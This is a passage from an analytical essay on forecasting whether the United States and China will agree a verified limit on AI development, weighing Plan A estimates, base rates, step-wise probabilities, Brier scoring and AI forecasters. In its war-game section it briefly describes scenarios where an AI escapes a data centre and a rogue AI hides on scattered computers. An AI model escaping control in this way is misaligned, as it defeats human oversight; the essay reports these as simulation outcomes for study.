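The two ranges for Plan A may not conflict. "Something like it" covers more outcomes than the plan itself, which could explain why 5–20% is higher than 3–15%. Some authors may also have raised their estimates after the Hugging Face attack in July. Kokotajlo's original 15% is the top of Friedman's range, so he may have been the most hopeful of the group. Friedman describes his range as the estimates of individual authors, so it shows how much they disagree rather than a margin of error around a shared best guess.

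These probabilities are personal judgements by people who want the plan to happen. They have a reason to overstate its chances, because nobody will work on a proposal that seems hopeless. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo calls the plan "likely enough to be taken seriously". But a modest number makes the forecasters look realistic and keeps up the sense of alarm, which gives them a reason to understate its chances too. It isn't obvious which incentive is stronger.

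The plan has no stated deadline, but it has to start before an intelligence explosion does. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI would probably reach that point by 2030, so most of his 18% must fall within about four years, or nearly 5% a year. For a forecaster who expected an intelligence explosion in 2047, the same 18% would mean less than 1% a year.

The authors' figures also allow a rough estimate for rung 7, a verified limit that lasts at least five years. The 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years that Friedman reports leaves a 52% chance that the deal survives. If the yearly risk were constant, the chance of surviving five years would be the square root of 0.52, or 72%. Kokotajlo's 18% would then become

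0.18 × 0.72 = 0.13

or 13% for a deal that lasts five years, and about 9% for one that lasts ten. The five-year figure may be slightly high. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says that the plan is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI system, and that this is most likely to happen early.

In the same interview he cites a roughly 15% chance that the world suffers a total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. This is separate from his original 15% estimate that they will adopt the plan.

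### Why did Kokotajlo change his mind?

Plan A is one of five options that the AI Futures Project thinks an American president might face in 2028 or 2029. Kevin Frazier, who hosted the Lawfare podcast, said that Kokotajlo had changed his estimates for two of them after the Hugging Face attack.

| Plan | What the United States does | Agreed limit with China? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
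| A | Makes a deal for a verified slowdown | Yes | 15% | 18% |
| B | Slows down slightly and holds China back, perhaps by sabotage | No | | |
| C | Slows down by a few months but keeps its lead | No | | |
| D | Races at full speed | No | 30% | 20% |
| S | Makes a deal to shut AI development down | Yes | | |
| B, C, S and anything else, by subtraction | | | 55% | 62% |

Kokotajlo didn't dispute these figures, but he didn't explain them either, because Frazier's next question was about criticism of the plan. The best clue to his reasoning comes from earlier in the conversation, when he said he was very encouraged that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this internationally. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the petition. Until recently, he said, the companies had basically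 told everyone they would race at full speed.

That would explain why the chance of Plan D fell by ten points while the chance of Plan A rose by only three. A company that accepts a slowdown makes an all-out race less likely, but China still has to agree before there can be a deal. Most of the ten points went to outcomes such as Plan C, in which the United States slows down a little by itself. Plan A's rise from 15% to 18% is small in any case. A forecaster should make a change of that size after seeing evidence that is about 1.2 times as likely if Plan A is coming as if it isn't.

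The table also shows that Kokotajlo's 18% covers only some of the possible limits. Plan S would also count as a limit, as would a looser deal that resembled neither plan. From these figures alone, his probability of some agreed limit could be anywhere from 18% to 80%. His remark that any major deal with China seems unlikely suggests that it is below 50%, which still leaves a wide range.

### Deals in war games

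The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most games begin a few months before AI research is fully automated and cover about a year in six or seven turns. Kokotajlo says the American and Chinese players quite commonly agree to a radical shutdown, though this is not the usual result. They often agree after an AI has escaped from a data centre, and by then it is usually too late.

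Three or four games ended in almost the same position. An international agreement had shut down most data centres, one or both of the leading powers were running a small covert project, and a rogue AI was hiding on scattered computers.

Turning these results into a probability of 3% or 4% would be a mistake, because the organisers choose the starting point, whoever plays the AI systems decides whether they are dangerous, and the players lose nothing in real life by agreeing to unplug a data centre. But the games suggest that a deal after a disaster may be more likely than a deal in time to prevent one. The question set out earlier would count either deal, while Plan A is meant to come in time to prevent a disaster. Someone who accepts this pattern should therefore give a higher probability to an agreed limit than to Plan A.

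In about ten other games, the players started from an informal agreement between the US and China to pursue something like Plan A. These games went much better on average, but in roughly two of them, a new administration dropped the deal after a few years and raced ahead. This fits the authors' view that a deal could easily fail within a decade.

### A score that looks like a probability

The broadest survey of expert opinion is Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, which collected 362 responses for the Council on Foreign Relations between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents used a slider to show how coherent they expected the world's AI governance to be in 2035. The slider ranged from each major country running its own competing system to all major countries following common rules with some means of enforcement.

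On a scale where 100 is fully coherent, the median answer was 29 and the mean was 32. More than 80% of respondents chose a number below 50.

The slider measured how coherent the rules would be, not how likely they were, so a score of 29 doesn't mean a 29% chance of a global AI agreement. A respondent could be certain that the world would end up with a patchwork that scored 29, and still give a limit on growth no chance. The scale also doesn't match the ladder, because common testing standards would make governance more coherent without slowing anyone down, and a strict cap agreed by the United States and China could leave the rest of the world as fragmented as before.

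Respondents most often chose a bilateral US–China agreement as the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral one. That makes a bilateral agreement the first thing for a forecaster to watch for, but it doesn't mean respondents expected either agreement. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% thought it would have minimal consequences. The survey closed a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so these answers weren't reactions to it.

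The results mostly reflect American foreign policy opinion. Brandt and Segal recruited members of the Council and of partner institutes in other countries. About 84% of respondents were in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey provides very little evidence of what Chinese experts expect. Nearly three quarters rated themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39% said the same about technical developments in AI.

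### What does "very, very unlikely" mean?

Official bodies have tried to attach numbers to phrases like Chan's, but they don't agree on the numbers.

| Phrase | American intelligence agencies | UN climate panel (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Next term down | 1–5% ("remote") | 0–5% ("extremely unlikely") |

On the American scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, the same range that Plan A gives for its own plan. Chan's second "very" probably means he would go lower, perhaps to 1–5%. But he was talking to a reporter and not using an official scale, so 10% is possible too.

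Even professionals who agree on a phrase can mean different things by it. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the estimate, meant a chance of about 65%. After learning that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much less, he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

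Readers have the same trouble even when they have a definition. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the climate panel's reports (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, 2014). People tended to choose numbers closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean more likely than the panel meant. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase. Many readers of Chan's remark may therefore imagine a higher chance than he had in mind.

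A phrase can also push readers towards a conclusion. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found in 1999 that people were much readier to recommend a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working than one whose success was "quite uncertain", although they understood the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. Similarly, Plan A treats a chance of around 10% as a reason to try, while Friedman treats much the same number as an admission that the plan is not "a plausible geopolitical scenario". He gives no estimate, so it isn't clear whether he thinks Plan A's is wrong.

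"The foreseeable future" is just as vague. Chan may have meant the rest of Trump's term or the next ten years. The table shows what his remark would imply for the nine years from 2027 to 2035 if he meant about three years and the yearly chance stayed the same afterwards.

| Chance within three years | Chance within nine years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 2% | 6% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 27% |

Other verbal judgements are even harder to convert into probabilities. Ferguson saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement in June 2026, but he was describing the present, and someone who thought a deal quite likely by 2035 could have said the same. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu thought it "unlikely" that regulation could block explosive growth, but governments might still sign a treaty that failed to block it.

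### How far do the forecasters really disagree?

If Chan meant a 2% chance of a treaty within three years, Kokotajlo's 18% for Plan A is nine times as high. But a proper comparison requires both numbers to refer to the same event, such as any agreed limit that takes effect by the end of 2035. The adjustments below use invented assumptions, so they show only how much the definitions could matter.

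| | Chan | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2% | 18% |
| Extended to the end of 2035 | 6% | 18% |
| Including other kinds of limit | 12% | 30% |

Kokotajlo's number doesn't change in the second row, because he expects the matter to be settled well before 2035. In the third row, Chan's figure doubles on the assumption that half of all agreed limits would be treaties or grand bargains and the rest would be matching national laws or a temporary pause. Kokotajlo's rises by 12 points on the assumption that a fifth of the 62% he leaves for other outcomes would include some agreed limit.

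His probability is now two and a half times Chan's instead of nine times. If Chan meant 5% within three years, the same steps would raise Chan's probability to 29%, and the two would hardly disagree. If Chan meant 1% for the whole period to 2035, it would rise to only 2%, and they would disagree widely. The definitions could account for most of the gap, but nobody can be sure without asking Chan for a number and a date.

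Any remaining disagreement is probably about how quickly politics can change. Chan's view fits what the two governments have said and done so far. Kokotajlo thinks that record is a poor guide. He says people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after AI has transformed the world. His main example is the Trump administration, which went from opposing almost all AI regulation to restricting the release of a Claude model.

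That fast reversal should make a forecaster wary of saying 1%. But the government was changing its mind about one company's product, a decision it could make alone and reverse at any time. Friedman points out that Plan A would need far more from an American president, who would have to direct private laboratories and data centres while Congress, the courts, federal agencies and the states could all obstruct him. China would have to become much more open to outside auditors. Friedman argues that the plan gives both countries China's control over industry and America's openness to inspection. A frightened government can change its policy in a week, but acquiring those abilities would take much longer.

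The estimates were also made at different times of the year. Kokotajlo's 18% dates from early August, before the September summit and the new incident channel. Chan spoke shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and before Trump's APEC speech against limits.

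## How should such a probability be argued?

Kokotajlo gave Plan A an 18% chance without showing how he reached that number, so a critic can't tell which of his assumptions to dispute. A forecaster can avoid this by starting from historical precedent, breaking the event into steps, and accounting for any routes to it that those steps leave out.

The example below does this for a verified limit between the United States and China (rung 6 on the ladder of outcomes) that takes effect between January 2027 and the end of 2030. This event is defined more strictly and has an earlier deadline than the one in the forecasting question set out earlier, so it should be less likely. The inputs illustrate the method and aren't a forecast.

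### A starting point from history

The closest reference class is a first limit on strategic arms between two nuclear rivals. It contains one deal in 88 years, so the chance of a deal within four years is

1 − (1 − 1/88)^4 = 0.045

or about 4.5%. That one deal was SALT I, which each side checked with its own satellites, so it would count as verified.

A single success is very little evidence. A standard 90% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.06% to 5.4% a year, or 0.2% to 19% over four years. The 4.5% is a sensible starting point, but the evidence doesn't rule out an estimate of 10%.

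The need for verification probably isn't a reason to go lower, because it is more likely to determine whether the United States and China make a deal than which kind they make. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and some of the others rely only on countries reporting on themselves or discussing any concerns. But the United States and China trust each other so little that they would probably insist on checks before accepting any serious limit on AI.

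### Four steps to a deal

The next stage is to list what has to happen. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Chance | Reason for doubt | Reason for hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaderships come to fear unlimited growth | 40% | Trump opposes a slowdown | An accident or a new president could change American policy |
| Terms exist that both would accept | 35% | Terms that attract China may put off the United States | Both could gain if they fear a race enough |
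| Each can check the other well enough | 50% | Monitoring devices are still in small pilots | Most AI chips are in large data centres |
| The deal takes effect by the end of 2030 | 50% | Past limits took a median of seven years | The test ban took effect within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis |

The chance of all four is

0.4 × 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.035

or 3.5%.

The 50% for checking shows why the order of the steps matters. This third step applies only if both governments are already frightened and have acceptable terms in view, and governments in that position could spend billions of dollars on the equipment that checking still lacks. For a world like today's, 50% would be generous. According to Friedman, core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track, even by Plan A's own assessment.

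Small changes to the inputs make a large difference to the result. If each step is 15 percentage points more likely, the result is 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 12%. If each is 15 points less likely, it is 0.6%. Few people could give a convincing reason for choosing 40% over 55% for the first step, so the 3.5% is a rough estimate. The steps are more useful for finding where two forecasters disagree. If one says 3.5% and the other 12%, they can compare their estimates for each step and debate the one where they differ most.

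### Other routes to the same result

The four steps describe a deal that two governments negotiate because both fear growth. A government without that fear might also accept a limit if its rival threatened to sabotage its data centres or cut off its supply of chips.

The United States and China might also reach a tacit deal without formal talks. The United States would limit its own companies, China would match the limit, and each would watch the other's data centres by satellite. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A's list of options leaves out a president who slows down alone and hopes that China will follow. Under the criteria set out earlier, a tacit deal would count only if both governments publicly made their limits conditional on each other's.

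Suppose a deal under threat has a 1% chance and a tacit deal that meets the criteria has a 0.5% chance. Adding them to the 3.5% gives 5%.

This addition works only if the routes don't overlap. The four steps already include an emergency shutdown after an AI disaster, because both leaderships would be afraid by then, so it doesn't count as another route. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a forecaster can also inflate the total by listing many routes and slightly overestimating each. Ten routes at 3% each would add up to 30%, and hardly anyone can tell a 3% chance from a 0.5% chance by intuition.

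The last stage is to combine this result with the base rate. The simplest way is to average them.

| Inputs | Four steps | With other routes | Averaged with the 4.5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step 15 points lower | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| As in the example | 3.5% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Each step 15 points higher | 11.6% | 13.1% | 8.8% |

Giving both methods equal weight is a judgement, and a forecaster who thinks AI has little in common with missiles should give history less weight. The closeness of 5.0% to 4.5% should not reassure us, because anyone who chooses the steps' probabilities after seeing the base rate can easily make the two agree.

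### Steps that depend on each other

A common error is to estimate the chance of each step separately and multiply the results as if the steps were independent. Suppose a frightening AI accident has an even chance of happening, and each of the four steps has an 80% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each step then has a 45% chance overall, and multiplying the four together gives about 4%. But the chance of all four steps is 41% if the accident happens and almost zero if it doesn't, so the correct answer is about 20%, five times as high.

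Dependence between the countries' decisions can also make a deal less likely. For example, China catching up would make one country keener on a deal and the other less keen. Suppose each country has a 60% chance of accepting a given set of terms. If their decisions were independent, the chance that both accept would be 36%. But if whatever attracts one tends to put off the other, it could be as low as 20%.

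Better checking can also make the terms less acceptable, since stricter inspections expose more secrets. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, attempts to protect those secrets leave doubts that domestic opponents can exploit. For example, stricter inspections might raise the chance of good enough checking from 50% to 70% but cut the chance of acceptable terms from 35% to 25%. The product of the two would stay at 17.5%, so the stricter inspections would not make an agreement more likely.

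### Too many steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, from early scrutiny to the final contest for delegates, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he won. The original 2% might still have been reasonable, since many people were surprised. The clearer mistake was to assume an even chance at each remaining stage, because a candidate who had survived four was probably much stronger than Silver had thought.

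The multiple-stage fallacy is to split an event into many steps, give each a moderate probability, multiply them, and trust the tiny result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, warns that this can "drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero". People tend to avoid giving any step a very high probability because doing so seems overconfident, so each extra step lowers the estimate.

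A sceptic of an AI deal could add that the Senate must not block it, the Chinese army must go along with it, Taiwan must cooperate, the companies must obey, the chipmakers must join and no spy scandal may interrupt the talks. Giving each of these six conditions a 70% chance, which sounds generous, would cut the 3.5% to 0.4%. But some of these conditions are already part of the fourth step, and others would be much more likely to be met if two presidents badly wanted a deal. Taiwan's cooperation, for example, might then be 95% likely.

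Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct if the probabilities are right, so Yudkowsky goes too far in thinking people should give up the method altogether. jefftk defended it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, though he agreed that people can misuse it. Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) an especially bad example. A forecaster can reduce the danger by using few steps (four is probably enough here) and by imagining, before estimating each one, that the earlier steps have happened.

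### Stories that seem likely

A detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it is. In July 1982, psychologists asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and its average was 0.47%, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

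Plan A is open to the same misreading. Its story includes American data centres in Mongolia, permits for robots and a regulatory dispute in 2031. Each detail makes it easier to imagine the plan working but lowers the chance that events will follow the whole story. The *Plan A by AI 2040* review places the narrative "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty", and Plan A doesn't claim that the story is likely. Astral Codex Ten explains that the story makes America wise by "narrative fiat", while other countries still have to behave believably. Readers may remember how believable China's reaction seemed and forget that the story assumes the American decision.

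A vivid story of failure can mislead in the same way. Someone who reads about a Chinese general hiding chips in a mountain may judge that plot more likely than cheating in general.

The essay *Burdensome Details* advises forecasters to be wary of the word "and", and to cut the probability sharply whenever a prediction joins two details. Counting cases also helps. In another of the psychologists' experiments, 65% of students gave a combined event a higher percentage than one of its parts. When students instead estimated how many people out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. A forecaster could imagine 100 versions of the next four years, count those with any verified limit, and then count how many of those resemble Plan A.

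### Convenient comparisons and interested forecasters

Silver also chose his comparisons badly. According to Morris (2016), he likened Trump to flimsy earlier candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann. If Silver had compared Trump with candidates who led the polls for months, he would have started from a much higher probability. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, adds that the data had long pointed towards Trump, but Silver had gone beyond the data without building a proper statistical model. Silver later thought he should have started at 10–12%.

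People who argue about AI deals also choose historical comparisons that support their side. The National Institute for Public Policy compares Chinese AI policy with Germany's behaviour under the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet arms control, which makes a deal look foolish. Kokotajlo makes cooperation look achievable by comparing Plan A with the wartime alliance against Germany. Neither comparison fits well, because the victors imposed the Treaty of Versailles and the wartime allies shared an enemy.

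The reference classes in the earlier table of yearly rates imply four-year probabilities from 3% to 32%. The lowest comes from limits on general economic capacity, and the highest from proposals to limit the rivals' main strategic weapons. A forecaster who picks a class after seeing these results can justify a low or a high estimate. It is more honest to choose the class first, explain why it fits, and show what the others would have given.

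The team behind Plan A has reasons to skew its estimates, but they are still worth considering. Zvi points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the team has strong forecasting records and that one member, Ryan Greenblatt, came second out of 413 AI forecasters in 2025. But people who are good at predicting AI progress may not be good at predicting what Xi Jinping will sign. Opponents also have reasons to skew their estimates. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that slowing everyone else down would benefit China, and anyone who believes this has a reason to make a deal sound impossible. Wishful thinking is harder to hide when each side gives a separate probability for every step instead of a single percentage.

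### Politics that look permanent

In early 1971 the United States and the People's Republic of China had no diplomatic relations, and American soldiers were fighting a Chinese-backed army in Vietnam. Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing that July, and President Nixon followed in February 1972. A forecaster who assumed that both governments would keep their policies would have been badly wrong within a year.

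The same assumption would make a limit on AI look almost impossible now, because Trump opposes one. The 40% in the first step instead allows for two ways in which American policy could change. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Trump changes his mind and, if he doesn't, a 25% chance that the next president becomes afraid in time. The total is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

if, for simplicity, China's leaders would be afraid too in both cases. A forecaster who forgot about the next president would halve the first step and therefore the final answer.

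The timing also affects the last step, because a president who takes office in January 2029 would have less than two years to bring a deal into force. The 50% chance of finishing in time could therefore be an average of 65% if Trump changes his mind and 35% if only his successor does.

Assuming that any change will help would be just as wrong, because a new president might be more hostile to China than Trump, and a war over Taiwan could end the talks.

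### Can a forecast change the outcome?

Unlike a weather forecast, a political forecast may affect the outcome by changing what people do. The New York Times columnist Jim Rutenberg argued that Silver's 2% made journalists less eager to investigate Trump than the rivals they took more seriously (Salon's *Data journalism didn't fail* (2016) quotes him). If he was right, the forecast may have helped Trump win the nomination.

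A prediction that an AI deal is hopeless could help make itself true. Officials who believed it would have little reason to draft terms or pay for monitoring devices, and without these a frightened president in 2029 would have nothing ready to offer. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a related criticism of Plan A, that constant talk of a race with China reinforces the race. Kokotajlo, who had described AI development as a race because policymakers in Washington already saw it that way, told Lawfare that Ngo might be right.

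Optimism could cause trouble too. If companies expected a cap on chips in 2030, they might rush to buy as many as possible beforehand, especially if they thought each country's share would depend on what it already owned.

This makes it harder to say what an accurate forecast is. Suppose that governments will pay for monitoring devices only if experts put the chance of a deal at 5% or more. Without the devices the real chance is 2%, and with them it is 8%. An expert consensus on either number would then be correct. It is best to publish two conditional forecasts, 2% if governments don't pay for the devices and 8% if they do. Readers can then see how much difference the devices make, and the forecaster doesn't have to exaggerate to encourage governments to buy them.

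Any one forecast probably has little effect. Neither Trump nor Xi is likely to change his policy because a research group says 3% instead of 6%. A belief that spreads among officials over several years could matter much more.

### Is an unlikely deal worth working for?

A forecast that a deal is unlikely doesn't settle whether to work for one. That depends on how much the work would change the deal's chances, how valuable the deal would be, and how much money and effort the work would take. A campaign that raises the chance of a deal from 3% to 5% achieves twice as much as one that raises the chance of an equally valuable outcome from 60% to 61%.

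Suppose a $1 billion programme to develop monitoring devices raises the chance of good enough checking from 50% to 60%. The chance of a deal through the four steps rises from 3.5% to 4.2%, or by 0.7 of a percentage point. The programme is then worth its cost if a deal would be worth more than

$1 billion / 0.007 = $143 billion

which is about 0.5% of what the United States produces in a year. Someone who thinks that a deal would prevent a catastrophe would consider that a bargain. Someone who thinks that it would hand China the lead would object even if the programme were free, because for him a higher chance of a deal is a loss. These two people could agree on the 3.5% and still disagree completely about what to do.

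The four steps also help show where effort might matter most. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of acceptable terms would raise the total to 4.5%, slightly more than the same improvement in checking would. But engineers can improve monitoring devices without persuading either president, while nobody knows how to make Washington and Beijing ten points more likely to agree on terms. A premature campaign might also backfire by hardening the opposition or using up political support that a later attempt would need.

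Plan A's supporters argue mainly from the stakes. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo defends the plan because he considers every alternative worse, though he thinks it would still leave a high risk of catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten adds the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that the people who have a plausible plan ready will decide what happens next. By this reasoning, preparation could be worthwhile even if the chance of a deal is close to zero until the crisis comes.

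A person can reject Plan A as a forecast and still support some of the work towards it. Dave Friedman does, calling research on verification and stronger domestic regulators "sensible investments". Even without a grand bargain, a government could use them to police its own companies. That matters a great deal if the chance of a verified deal by 2030 is about 5%, because the money would probably have to be justified without one.

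## How can the estimates be checked?

Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of an agreed limit by the end of 2035, another gives 20%, and no deal is reached. The first did better, but the second may still have been right, because 20% already meant a deal was unlikely.

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and result:

(*f* − *x*)^2

Here *f* is the forecast, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If no deal comes, the 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and the 20% forecast scores 0.04, which is 16 times as high. But that ratio overstates the evidence for the 5% forecast. The chance of seeing no deal would be 95% if the 5% forecast were right and 80% if the 20% forecast were right, so the absence of a deal favours the 5% forecast by only about 1.2 to 1.

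The two forecasters would need about 18 independent questions with these same forecasts, all ending without the event, for the results to favour the 5% forecast by 20 to 1. A single event would cancel about eight non-events, because the second forecaster thought it four times as likely. Allowing for such events, they should expect to need about 32 questions, even if the true probability is 5% each time. There is only one US–China deal to wait for, so any check before 2035 has to use other evidence, such as the forecasters' records, the logic of their numbers and events that come sooner.

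### What counts as a good record

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, but calibration alone doesn't make her useful. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposed treaties succeed. Someone who gives each of them a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), but can't say which ones are more likely to succeed. A better forecaster might give 40% to 20 treaties, of which eight succeed, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which two succeed. She is equally well calibrated, and her score is 0.0675.

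The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance can expect a score of 0.09 if she reports 10%, and 0.10 if she reports either 0% or 20%.

The Brier score adds little extra penalty for extreme confidence, though. If a deal happened, a forecast of 1% would score 0.98 and a forecast of 5% would score 0.90. The logarithmic score, −ln(*f*) for an event that happens, would give the same forecasts 4.6 and 3.0. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, recommend the logarithmic score for disasters, because it penalizes people who dismissed something that then occurred. For the same reason, it suits a question that many people are tempted to answer with "never".

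### How well do people forecast politics?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts, mostly about events one to five years away. Specialists struggled to predict better than experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat a simple extension of past rates when predicting changes of leader or policy, both of which matter for an AI deal.

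Later results were better. In 2010 IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, launched a tournament to find the best ways of forecasting world events. Tetlock's team recruited most of the volunteers, and its project had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). The most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. They could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary participants could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

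Tetlock said in a talk at the Long Now Foundation that three things had made forecasts more accurate: good teamwork, extra weight for the best forecasters, and "extremizing", which means moving the group's average further from 50%. Extremizing makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence that point the same way. Forecasters of an AI deal mostly read the same statements by Trump and Xi, so moving their average from 5% to 2% would probably be a mistake.

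Those questions resolved within months. The best evidence on longer forecasts comes from a small study that Tetlock began in 1988, with 13 forecasters, and extended in 1997, with 34. The forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The table gives their average Brier scores. The "past rate" column shows the score from giving every case the frequency that was later observed, which nobody could have known at the time.

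| Question | Years ahead | Share that happened | Past rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

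Nuclear experts forecast well even over 25 years. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% to the rest. Expertise on borders gave no advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is much better understood than the politics of secession. Forecasting an AI deal requires both kinds of knowledge. Engineers may be able to predict when monitoring devices will work, but there is less reason to think expertise helps predict what two leaders will sign.

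The study has serious limits. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and participants had about a minute for each country. The scale also had no values between 0 and 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero, so the study can't show whether people can tell a 2% event from a 6% one. This matters because most published estimates for an AI deal are close to that range.

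None of these results is specifically about treaties. A treaty's timing is probably harder to predict than a bomb test's, because a country can test a bomb by itself but a treaty needs two governments to agree at the same time.

An AI deal also depends on how fast AI improves, and forecasters have a poor record on that. Between 2021 and 2023, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as a set of competition mathematics problems, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). One group of superforecasters made the largest errors. In a broader test, 169 people made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. When Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject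 experts were about equally accurate. A panel on AI deals should therefore include both.

### The AI forecasters of 2026

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters on short-term questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals beat AI systems in all four quarterly contests that Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and that three of the wins were statistically significant. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professionals ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

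In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring improving machines against this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

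A good score on ForecastBench may not show that an AI system can forecast a treaty on AI. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and the systems are given the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 forecasters on the leaderboard and found none that reliably beat that price. A system could score well by staying close to it, but no such price exists for a new question about an AI treaty in 2035.

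Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far were mostly very short-term. Nobody has shown that AI can forecast well over ten years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists further doubts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The best forecasters, human and AI, also keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which the essay counts as one of their failures.

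According to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), earlier research also found that language models revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrives. This matters for anyone who wants an AI to follow the diplomacy. AI systems are already useful for finding precedents and reading Chinese documents, and a forecaster could reasonably include one in a panel, but their success in tournaments is not a reason to prefer their estimate for 2035.

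### Scoring the forecasts of the summits

The September and November summits were a chance to test the forecasts of people who follow US–China relations. But almost all public forecasts of the summits seem to have been made in words, without numerical probabilities, which makes them hard to score.

Before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan predicted that there would be no AI arms control treaty any time soon, and so far there hasn't been one. If he meant a 3% chance of a treaty at that summit alone, his Brier score is 0.0009, compared with 0.01 for someone who said 10% (lower is better). This is only weak evidence that Chan's estimate was better, because he would have given the actual outcome a 97% chance and the other forecaster 90%. His actual forecast has no end date, so it is still open.

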